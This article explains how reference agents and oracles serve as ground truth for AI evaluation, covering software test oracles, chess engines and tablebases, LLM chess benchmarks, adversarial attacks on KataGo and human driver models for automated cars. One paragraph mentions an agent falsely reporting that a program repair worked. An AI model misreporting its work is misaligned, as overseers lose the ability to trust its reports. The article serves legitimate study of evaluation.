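# Reference agents and oracles as ground truth for evaluating another AI agent

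## What does it mean to measure one agent against another?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, such as moves in a game, calls to software tools or the steering of a car, to achieve a goal. One common way to evaluate an agent is to compare it with a second agent or program that serves as the standard. The standard may be a chess engine, a formula for optimal play, a model of a careful driver, a recorded solution or a stronger language model. The result is usually a number, often the share of cases in which the two agree, and the quality of the standard limits how informative that number can be.

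In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) asked several language models for the best move in each of 1,000 positions from human games. They marked the answers using Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A move counted as a mistake if it cut the player's expected win rate by 10% or more compared with Stockfish's choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol avoided a mistake on its first move in 86.8% of the positions.

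Here GPT-5.6-Sol is the evaluated agent and Stockfish is the reference, but the ground truth is what the move actually does to the game if both sides play perfectly from then on. Nobody has worked that out for most positions with many pieces on the board. The 86.8% is therefore a rate of agreement with Stockfish, within a tolerance that the experimenters chose. Others set different tolerances. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, left 60 of its 325 positions out of the scoring because the move lowered the winning chance by 10 to 20 points, a margin at which human annotators routinely disagree with the engine.

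### The oracle problem

Software testers faced the same problem decades earlier. After running a program on some input, they need a way to decide whether the output is correct. Whatever they use to decide is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The software-testing site DevelopSense quotes Howden's 1981 definition, which requires an "external mechanism" for checking output. This can be a table, hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal description of requirements.

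An oracle is sometimes easy to find. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. It returns "false" for 1900, and the tester knows this is right because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Most programs have no such rule, and the lack of a reliable way to tell right output from wrong is called the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker, the other early source of the idea, described the extreme case of programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Weyuker also saw that a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a program that gives 4.2 as the cosine of an angle has a fault, because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

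Barr and colleagues put the matter formally. An oracle D is a function that accepts or rejects a run of the system, and for some runs it may return no verdict at all. Ground truth, G, is an oracle too, but a conceptual one. It covers every run and is always right, and outside trivial cases nobody can know it. Two properties relate a real oracle to this ideal one:

- D is sound if everything it accepts is correct: D(a) ⇒ G(a).
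- D is complete if it accepts everything that is correct: G(a) ⇒ D(a).

An oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete. An unsound oracle passes some defective work, while an incomplete one fails some good work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats checking the oracle as part of testing.

A good oracle is even harder to write for agents built on language models. For an ordinary function, the tester can write down the expected output and compare. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may answer the same request differently on two occasions and be right both times. What counts as acceptable can also depend on who is asking. An oracle that accepts only one wording will be incomplete, while one loose enough to pass every good answer will probably pass some bad ones too.

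### A second program as the check

One way around the problem is to write the program twice. Davis and Weyuker introduced the pseudo-oracle, a separate version of the program written by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester gives both versions the same input and compares their outputs, without assuming that either is correct.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) turned this into a method for testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A generator produced random C programs, and several compilers processed each one. McKeeman kept the cases where the results differed, or where the compiler under test crashed or ran forever. Nobody had to work out in advance what each program should print. The method uses computer time to save human effort. Nearly all the tests reveal nothing, but even a handful of differences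 among millions of tests is a useful supply of bugs.

Suppose a program prints 7 when compiled with one compiler and 9 when compiled with another, and the C standard allows only one result. At least one compiler is wrong, but a person still has to work out whether it is the first, the second or both. This inference fails for constructs that the C standard leaves undefined, because two compilers can treat those differently without either being at fault. To screen out such cases, McKeeman reran every discrepant test with a check around each arithmetic operation and discarded the test if a check detected a violation of the standard.

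That condition often fails for agents. Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 chess positions in which at least five moves were within 3% of the best. They compared QUEEN, a small model they had trained to play and explain chess, with Leela, the chess network whose internal states QUEEN reads. The two chose different moves in 538 positions, but QUEEN's move ranked among the top five in 391 of those, so most of the disagreements are not evidence that either system made a mistake.

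Two programs can agree because they make the same mistake. With more versions, an evaluator can hold a vote by running k of them and accepting the most frequent output if enough versions produced it. Unlike a comparison of two, a vote can select an output when versions disagree, but it helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently. Mughal and Bilal rank references by that independence, with a separately developed implementation first, a comparison among existing implementations second, and a consensus among several implementations that one language model wrote last.

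### Answer key, judge and baseline

Stockfish, one of the references in the chess study, served as an answer key. For each position, it supplied a best move and a measure of how much worse any other move was.

The explanations that accompanied the moves had no answer key, since a move can be explained well in many different ways. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, score each explanation from 1 to 5, including its own. It gave itself 3.61 for the handling of chess concepts, the highest mark of the five models. For the choice of variations to discuss, it scored Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro slightly higher than itself, 3.55 to 3.51. With a single judge, readers cannot tell from scores like these whether the judge favoured its own explanations or wrote better ones.

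The median Grandmaster, rated 2730 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, served as a baseline, meaning a level to reach or beat. QUEEN's estimated rating was 2697 and GPT-5.6-Sol's was 2071. A baseline can't be used to judge a single move, because QUEEN may play a move that a typical Grandmaster would not, and that difference may make the move better.

Confusing these roles causes trouble, and the term "judge" causes the most because it suggests authority. Mughal and Bilal observe that the label "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced, but not why anyone should trust it. The judge may be applying a written specification or a rubric that a person supplied, or it may be relying only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the 83 studies of language-model oracles in their review reached verdicts without any specification.

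### What stands behind a reference

An evaluator could defend a disputed verdict with several kinds of evidence, which can be ranked roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Reference | What backs its verdict | Where the backing gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | A rule or proof that fixes the answer | A bug in the program, or a rule that does not fit the task |
| Recorded solution | A worked answer that reaches the goal | Other good solutions that nobody recorded |
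| Optimal agent derived from theory | A proof that no agent does better on average | Assumptions that the real task breaks |
| Stronger system | A record of better results | Its own errors, and any agent that surpasses it |
| Human expert, or a model of one | Training and experience | Experts who differ, and models that copy them imperfectly |
| Peer system | Its independence from the evaluated agent | Mistakes that both systems make |

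The leap-year rule belongs in the first row. For the second row, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated user by calling software tools that change a database. The benchmark stores one sequence of tool calls that meets the user's request. Its oracle executes that sequence and compares the resulting database with the one the agent produced, so an agent that reaches the same end state through different calls still passes that check. The oracle also requires certain strings of text in the agent's replies and accepts no alternatives to them.

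As an example of an optimal agent, consider one that predicts tosses of a coin drawn from a bag, where the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, the best estimate of the probability that the next toss will be heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so two heads in three tosses give 3/5. No predictor can do better on average, so any other predictor's distance from the formula measures its shortfall. This assumes that the coin was drawn as described. If most coins in the bag are fair, the formula reacts too strongly to a short run of heads, and an agent that departs from it may predict better.

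The table ranks kinds of backing, and particular cases will break the order. Mughal and Bilal make the same reservation about their own ranking of sources of authority, which they call conceptual. They note that a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested reference program. Similarly, Stockfish is in the fourth row, but it is more useful for judging a chess move than a proof about a different game.

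### Other oracles

In evaluation, an oracle is a reference whose verdict the evaluator treats as correct. An exact oracle, like the leap-year rule, is correct by construction, and an approximate one, like Stockfish, is usually right. The word has two other common meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that an imaginary computer, called an oracle machine, can consult to answer questions of some fixed kind in a single step. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1939. The questions may be ones that no ordinary program can settle, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. The box's answers are correct by definition, and nobody has to build it. In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that its builders restrict to answering questions, so that it cannot act on the world directly. Its answers aren't guaranteed to be true.

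Testing requires an oracle. DevelopSense holds that every test oracle is fallible, and that a comparison can therefore expose a fault but never prove that none remains.

### Behaviour and internal states

So far, we have compared only systems' outputs. In the coin example, one predictor could keep running counts of heads and tosses and apply the formula, while another looks up the right prediction in a stored table of all 2,047 sequences of up to ten tosses. The two would agree 100% of the time on any test of ten tosses or fewer, but after the eleventh toss the second would have nothing to look up. A longer test would reveal the difference, and so would inspecting what each predictor holds in memory.

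There is an ongoing dispute of this kind in chess. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a very small language model, only on pairs of a position and its best move. The best version found a correct move in 84.6% of the positions in a set of checkmate puzzles, against 27.9% for ChessGPT-Base, a model more than a hundred times larger. Stockfish solves such puzzles by searching through continuations. Tang argues that KinGPT and other chess-trained language models owe their scores largely to pattern-matching, citing among other evidence a version trained only on positions from Stockfish's own games, which scored 2.2%. But that version was trained on about 55,000 positions and the others on more than 13 million, so its low score could reflect the amount of training data as well as the kind. Puzzle scores alone also can't show how a network arrives at its moves, because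 a network that answers directly may still look ahead. Bhaskar and colleagues cite earlier work that found tactical continuations encoded inside Leela, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without any explicit search.

The gap matters outside games as well. If an agent reports that its repair of a program worked when it did not, the report may be an honest error or a dishonest statement, depending on what the agent had concluded when it wrote the report. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) argues that the outcome of the task and the final report are not enough to establish what the agent had concluded. Evaluators still work mostly from behaviour, for a practical reason given by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of their most advanced models,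 so they have to observe how the models respond to selected inputs.

The comparison would be complicated even with access to the internals. A third coin predictor might count heads and tails where the first counts heads and tosses. After two heads in three tosses, the third holds the numbers 2 and 1, and the first holds 2 and 3. Adding the third predictor's numbers gives the number of tosses, and the two predictors will always agree. To recognise them as equivalent, an evaluator needs a rule that translates one predictor's states into the other's and still holds after every new toss.

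## How is an agent scored against a solver that knows the best move?

In chess nothing is hidden and nothing depends on chance. From any position, therefore, one of three things must be true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can hold the other to a draw. Game theorists call this the position's minimax value. Let +1 stand for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. A finished game has the value of its result. The value v(P) of any other position P depends on the positions that one move can reach:

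- if White is to move, v(P) is the largest value among them;
- if Black is to move, v(P) is the smallest.

Since v(P) already assumes the best available move, a move can only preserve the value for the player who makes it or worsen it. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, call a move that worsens it a blunder, such as one that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. An evaluator who knew v for every position could mark an agent's moves without choosing a tolerance.

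### Solved endgames

No computer can calculate v for the opening position, with its 32 pieces. Near the end of a game, a program can calculate v by working backwards. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks those that are checkmate. It then marks the positions from which the player to move can deliver checkmate, then those in which every legal move lets the opponent do so, and keeps stepping back. When a step marks nothing new, the unmarked positions are draws. The result is an endgame tablebase, which stores the minimax value of every position it covers, so checking a move requires only a lookup, not a search.

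Tablebases grow quickly with the number of pieces. There are about 3.8 trillion positions with six pieces, counting the kings, and about 424 trillion with seven. In 2018, revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced the first free seven-piece tablebase on the chess site Lichess. Lichess's *Op1* announced a partial eight-piece tablebase of about 69 terabytes. It covers roughly 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but, by Lichess's estimate, about half of those that come up in real games.

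A tablebase is an exact oracle only for the rules its builders assumed. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some forced wins take hundreds of moves, so a tablebase that ignores this rule will list a win where a real game would end in a draw. Anderson and colleagues judged the effect negligible for their study.

Even an exact oracle may not identify a single best move. Some tablebases record the distance to checkmate, and others record the distance to the next winning capture or promotion. In one textbook position, the best move by the first measure is a check that leads to mate in two, and the best move by the second is a rook capture that leads to mate in three. Both moves preserve the win, but an evaluator who counted only agreement with a single recommended move would mark one of them wrong.

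### What predicts a blunder

Anderson and colleagues used tablebases to find out when people make mistakes. They started with about 200 million games between amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between top players. From these they kept every position with six pieces or fewer and looked up each legal move. They dropped the positions that the player to move had already lost, since no move could make those worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

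They described each decision by the player's skill, the time left and the difficulty of the position. They measured skill by Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 0.91 points per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured time as the seconds left on the clock, which only the amateur data recorded, and restricted that data to games in which each player had three minutes in total. They used the tablebase to measure difficulty as blunder potential. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n, the chance that a player moving at random would blunder.

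A simple model fits the results fairly well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The probability of a blunder is then

b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. In a position with ten legal moves, three of them blunders, the formula gives amateurs a blunder rate of 3/108, or about 3%. If nine of the ten moves are blunders, it gives top players a rate of 9/109, or about 8%. In the real games, too, players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

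To compare the three kinds of information, Anderson and colleagues assembled 600,000 amateur decisions and trained a classifier to identify the blunders. Half of the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Ratings of the two players | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
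| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Skill still helps predict blunders. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, using 25 positions with over 500 recorded blunders each, the player's rating alone gave 62% accuracy. But across the whole data set, differences between positions mattered far more than differences between players. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones. Deliberate risk-taking could not explain this, because the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

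An error rate therefore depends on both the agent and the positions it faced. If two agents play separate games, the one with fewer blunders may have had easier decisions. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every language model the same 1,000 positions.

### From exact values to engine scores

Most positions in a chess game have too many pieces for a tablebase, so evaluators turn to an engine such as Stockfish, which searches ahead to a limited depth and scores the positions it reaches. Anderson and colleagues considered using an engine but decided against it, because an engine may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result, and it is hard to call the less preferred move an error. Labels based on the engine's scores would mix the player's mistakes with quirks of the scoring.

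Engines traditionally score positions in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is the engine's score for the best move minus its score for the move played, with both scores measured from the player's side.

Suppose the best move would keep a player at +0.50 and the move played leads to −0.10. The player loses 60 centipawns and goes from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage. Now suppose a player at +9.00 chooses a move that leads to +8.00. That loses 100 centipawns, but the player is still almost certain to win. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) says the main weakness of pawn-based measures is that the same loss means different things in a level position and a won one.

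The usual remedy is to convert scores into winning chances before subtracting. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, a benchmark for language models, use a formula from Lichess, which simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

The drop from +0.50 to −0.10 lowers the winning chance by 5.5 percentage points, from 54.6% to 49.1%, while the drop from +9.00 to +8.00 lowers it by only 1.5 points, from 96.5% to 95.0%.

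Engine scores can also give a player a negative loss, which is impossible with exact values. Ismail analysed more than 1.5 billion moves and added up the expected points that each player lost over a game. Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 points per game in world championship games, while Stockfish's average loss in games between engines was −0.14. A player's move can't raise the minimax value of a position for that player, so the scoring engine must have misjudged some positions. Ismail takes the negative averages as a sign that the engines playing were stronger than the ones scoring them. A negative average loss in other evaluations may likewise mean that the agent has become stronger than its reference.

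A weaker reference can be useful if a stronger one checks it. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared professional players with an engine restricted to roughly human strength, and used a far stronger engine to score both sets of moves. When the professionals moved quickly, they departed from the restricted engine's choice more often, but their moves tended to be better. Those quick moves would have looked like errors if they had been scored only by agreement with the restricted engine.

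### Language models under an engine's eye

Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish 17 to score every move, with a search depth of 20 half-moves and no time limit. They called a move a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chance by at least 30 percentage points, a mistake if by at least 20, and an inaccuracy if by at least 10. Under their formula, a move from a level position has to lose about 375 centipawns to count as a blunder, while a move by a player who is 900 centipawns ahead has to lose more than 700.

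These blunders differ from the ones a tablebase identifies. A tablebase would count any move that turns a forced win into a draw. The engine-based definition would miss such a move if Stockfish had scored the position as only slightly better for the player, and it also depends on search depth.

The language models played through tools that let them see the board, list the legal moves and make a move. Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random, and most struggled. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Many games ended before chess skill could decide them, because the model failed to choose a valid action within the allowed attempts. This happened in 71.9% of the non-reasoning models' games and 24.4% of the reasoning models' games.

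The move scores for three OpenAI models show a large gap in quality too. The setting in brackets is the amount of reasoning.

| Model | Blunders | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 4.1% |
| o4-mini (low) | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 4.2% | 19.5% |

The last row shows how much the choice of measure matters. o4-mini (medium) chose a different move from Stockfish more than 80% of the time, but only about 4% of its moves were blunders. Most of the moves that differed from Stockfish's lowered o4-mini's chance of winning by less than 30 points, and some may not have lowered it at all.

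The blunder rates are hard to compare, as Anderson and colleagues' results would predict, because each model faced the positions that arose in its own games. A model that quickly wins material from a random opponent then plays in positions where the winning-chance curve is nearly flat, so only a huge loss counts as a blunder. This may explain some of the gap between the models.

The models that did best against the random player then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. The strongest, OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached an estimated rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for Chess.com users. These models were from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated GPT-5.6-Sol's rating at 2071. That rating is on the Lichess scale, so it isn't directly comparable with o3's, but the improvement is clearly large.

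### Equal for the engine, unequal for people

An engine's score describes what should happen if both sides play strongly from then on. Ismail notes that this in effect assumes the engine will play against itself. A level score might depend on Black finding five difficult moves in a row, which a strong engine will do but a typical human may not.

Exact values have the same limitation. Anderson and colleagues describe two moves that both preserve a draw, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems. That move is the better practical choice, but a tablebase gives both the same value.

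Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, measured how far human results depart from engine scores. Park took 1,661 opening positions that Lichess players often reach and that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero. These positions came up 16.1 million times in a sample of games from October 2025. For each position, Park calculated a skew, which is White's average result minus the result predicted from the players' ratings and the time limit.

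Some skew would appear by chance in any sample, so Park split the accounts into two non-overlapping groups and measured each position's skew separately in both. If the skews were noise, those in one group would not predict those in the other. After Park removed effects common to a whole opening, a difference of one point between two positions in the first group predicted a difference of about 0.69 points in the second. The skews also persisted over time, with a corresponding figure of 0.90 between October 2025 and June 2026.

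A flaw specific to Stockfish is unlikely to explain the skews, because a second engine also rated 1,660 of the 1,661 positions as equal. The players' thinking times are also consistent with some of these positions being harder for one side. In the positions with the largest repeatable skews, the side that tended to do worse spent 67% longer on its move than the side that tended to do better.

We can't tell from Park's data whether the positions themselves cause the skews. People choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may know it better than their ratings suggest. The skews are also small, typically about two percentage points of White's score, and only 71 positions had a skew of five points or more in the same direction in both groups. An error of that size would rarely change whether a move counts as a 30-point blunder. It matters more when an evaluator wants to know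 whether an agent has reached positions that it, or its opponent, can handle.

Converting centipawns to winning chances raises a similar problem. Park points out that Lichess fitted its formula to games by players rated around 2300. Kolasani and colleagues applied it to much weaker language models. One of them, GPT-4o, drew 90% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. The formula converts a score of +9.00 to a 96.5% chance of winning, but there is little reason to expect such a weak player to win that often.

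### Superhuman play with blind spots

In the board game Go, even the strongest programs can be wrong about strong play, whereas the engine's score in the earlier examples was a good guide to strong play and sometimes a poor one to weaker players. Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

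Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, called an adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its numerical weights. It practised against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

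The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With a million visits KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%. At ten million visits, a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is still a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to recognise is in danger. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

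KataGo also estimates its own chance of winning, and an evaluator would use those estimates to score another player's moves. In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, its estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. An evaluator relying on those estimates would have rated the adversary's position as hopeless for most of the games it won.

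Consulting a second Go program might not have exposed the error. The adversary beat two other programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, without having trained against either. Human players using the same method have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. The programs seem to share the blind spot, so their agreement about such a position would be weak evidence that they are right.

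KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. A later version then won all 50 test games against the original adversary using only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a different design, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences, and the ring-shaped trap also worked against the transformer. The table gives results for the two defences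 that kept KataGo's original type of network, and each row is for a newly trained attacker.

| Defence | Visits per move by KataGo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known trap positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known trap positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from known trap positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
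| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences did make some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the fourth row won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. A different attacker produced the 42% in the last row. The 91% in the first row came from a new trap that did not involve a ring, so practising against one known weakness had not removed the others.

KataGo is still useful for marking ordinary games despite these results. People had analysed games with it since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they trained a program specifically to look for KataGo's errors. The risk of misjudgment is greater when the evaluated agent has trained against the reference, because the agent may have learned to reach positions that the reference misjudges.

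Go researchers still use KataGo for measurement. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by how much KataGo's forecast of who will own each point changes after small alterations to the board. The study repeats the measurement at four search settings, from 20 to 200 visits. This check can reveal noise from too little search, but it would not reveal a blind spot like the ring-shaped one, which persisted at ten million visits.

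## How does expert human behaviour become a standard for a machine?

Driving has no equivalent of a tablebase or Stockfish to supply the correct response when another car suddenly moves into the lane. Even a crash does not prove that the car behind drove badly, since some crashes are unavoidable. Regulators and companies therefore ask what a good human driver would have done. To get a repeatable answer, they build a computer model of that driver and run the model and the automated system through the same simulated scenes.

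### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations body that oversees international vehicle rules (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without input from the driver. It forbids such a system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Where no more specific rule applies, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An appendix describes this driver's behaviour in numbers, as guidance.

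The main case is a cut-in, where a car in the next lane moves into the automated car's path. The model driver responds as follows:

1. The driver ignores the other car while its centre stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. Once the car moves further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
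4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver never swerves.

Most of these figures come from Japanese research, including driving-simulator data for the 0.4 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h cuts in. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, so it shrinks by about 9.6 m before the model driver touches the brake and by another 7 m before the two speeds match. The model driver avoids a crash only if the gap was more than about 16.5 m when the other car left its normal wandering zone. By this standard, a crash was preventable if the gap at that moment was 18 m, but not if it was 15 m. Each extra tenth of a second in the response time would add 0.8 m to the required gap.

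A later version of the regulation added a second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model. It predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first and harder if a collision looks imminent.

### Testing the model drivers against people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in their everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers rebuilt each scene in a simulator, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

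| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The volunteers had a perfect record partly because the sample contained only near-crashes. But only three of the 685 events the researchers started from were crashes, so leaving them out probably made little difference. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones, than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have reacted sooner than the volunteers did.

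In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. The competent and careful driver model always waits 1.15 seconds, while people react faster to a faster threat. The Fuzzy Safety Model overreacted, often braking for small sideways movements and in one event for a car two lanes away.

If the model driver reacts too slowly, some crashes that ordinary people avoid will count as unpreventable, and an automated system could pass while driving worse than they do. If the model driver is too cautious, it may already have slowed down for a harmless drift when the real cut-in begins. It then avoids a crash that no human could have avoided, and the automated system has to match it.

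### NIEON, the driver who never looks away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, built its own reference, NIEON, a model of a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo simulates emergencies that other road users cause. Waymo requires its system to do about as well as NIEON or better in each group of similar scenarios, but not in every single scenario. No real driver performs at NIEON's level, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

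Waymo's researchers fitted NIEON's response times to recordings of human drivers. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain the principle in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. A driver has a default expectation of how the scene will unfold, and the response time starts when events begin to violate it. Evidence of a conflict then builds up, more quickly when the conflict develops faster. NIEON therefore responds faster when a conflict is more urgent, unlike the UN's competent and careful driver model.

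NIEON also has an advantage over any human driver, because Waymo simulates it braking in a straight line, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result. A human has to pick one without knowing how the others would have turned out. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge both this advantage and the need for expert judgement when applying the model to some scenarios.

An outside commentary, *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), supported such a high standard. This standard avoids an argument over which human to use, since a tired 16-year-old and a rested professional chauffeur present very different risks.

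### What 16 crashes can show

Waymo also tested its system against NIEON on reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In each simulation, the system or NIEON took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. Waymo (2022) reported the results, and the engineering society SAE published the study in April 2026 as *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Waymo's system prevented a crash in 12 of 16 conflicts, and NIEON in 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%, counting both the crashes they prevented and those they made less severe.

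Both results are good, but they differ by only two crashes. If Waymo's system prevented every crash that NIEON prevented, plus two more, the comparison depends on those two cases, and two equally good drivers would split them 2–0, one way or the other, half the time. If the 16 conflicts were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% range would be about 51% to 90% for Waymo's system and 39% to 82% for NIEON. These ranges overlap so much that the study can't establish which is better at avoiding collisions.

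The cases aren't a random sample, though, because each began as a crash that a human driver had failed to avoid. An automated system might also fail in situations that people handle without noticing, and a set of human failures would contain few of those. Waymo's broader testing programme also draws on near-crashes, its own test data and expert knowledge, which should help. But Kusano and colleagues don't weight those scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the programme doesn't estimate a crash rate either.

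The study also leaves out the important skill of avoiding emergencies by slowing down early, because it compares the system with NIEON only once a conflict has begun. Careful drivers avoid many emergencies this way. According to Waymo, in an earlier study of fatal crashes, its system avoided more than half of the preventable ones without any urgent manoeuvre.

### A reference that makes human mistakes

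In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. The Reference Driver also selects an action and can revise it as the situation develops.

It applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, that means making progress, staying in lane and not crashing. The model predicts many possible paths for the other car. It assumes that the car will follow traffic rules until it sees evidence to the contrary. At each step it works out how far its current plan falls short of the best outcome it could hope for. This shortfall is the surprise, ε, and the model adds it to a running total:

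E(now) = E(before) + λ × ε.

When E reaches 1, the model drops its plan and looks for a new one, such as braking or swerving.

The parameter λ largely determines how strict the reference is. If an evaluator doubles it, the model reacts after half as much accumulated surprise, so it responds sooner and will often be harder to beat. Schumann and colleagues found that λ mattered more than any other parameter they varied, and that moderate changes to it could shift reaction times a great deal. They set λ and 12 other parameters by hand so that the model's behaviour resembled human results in two kinds of emergency, one where a car ahead brakes suddenly and one where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane.

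They then tested the model on a third scenario without further tuning. In a Canadian driving simulator, participants approached a green light while a car from the right turned into their lane without giving way. Most participants avoided the car if it had first stopped at the line, but many hit it if it came straight through. The model showed the same pattern, and its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised the first two scenarios, although only 26 people took part in each version of the test.

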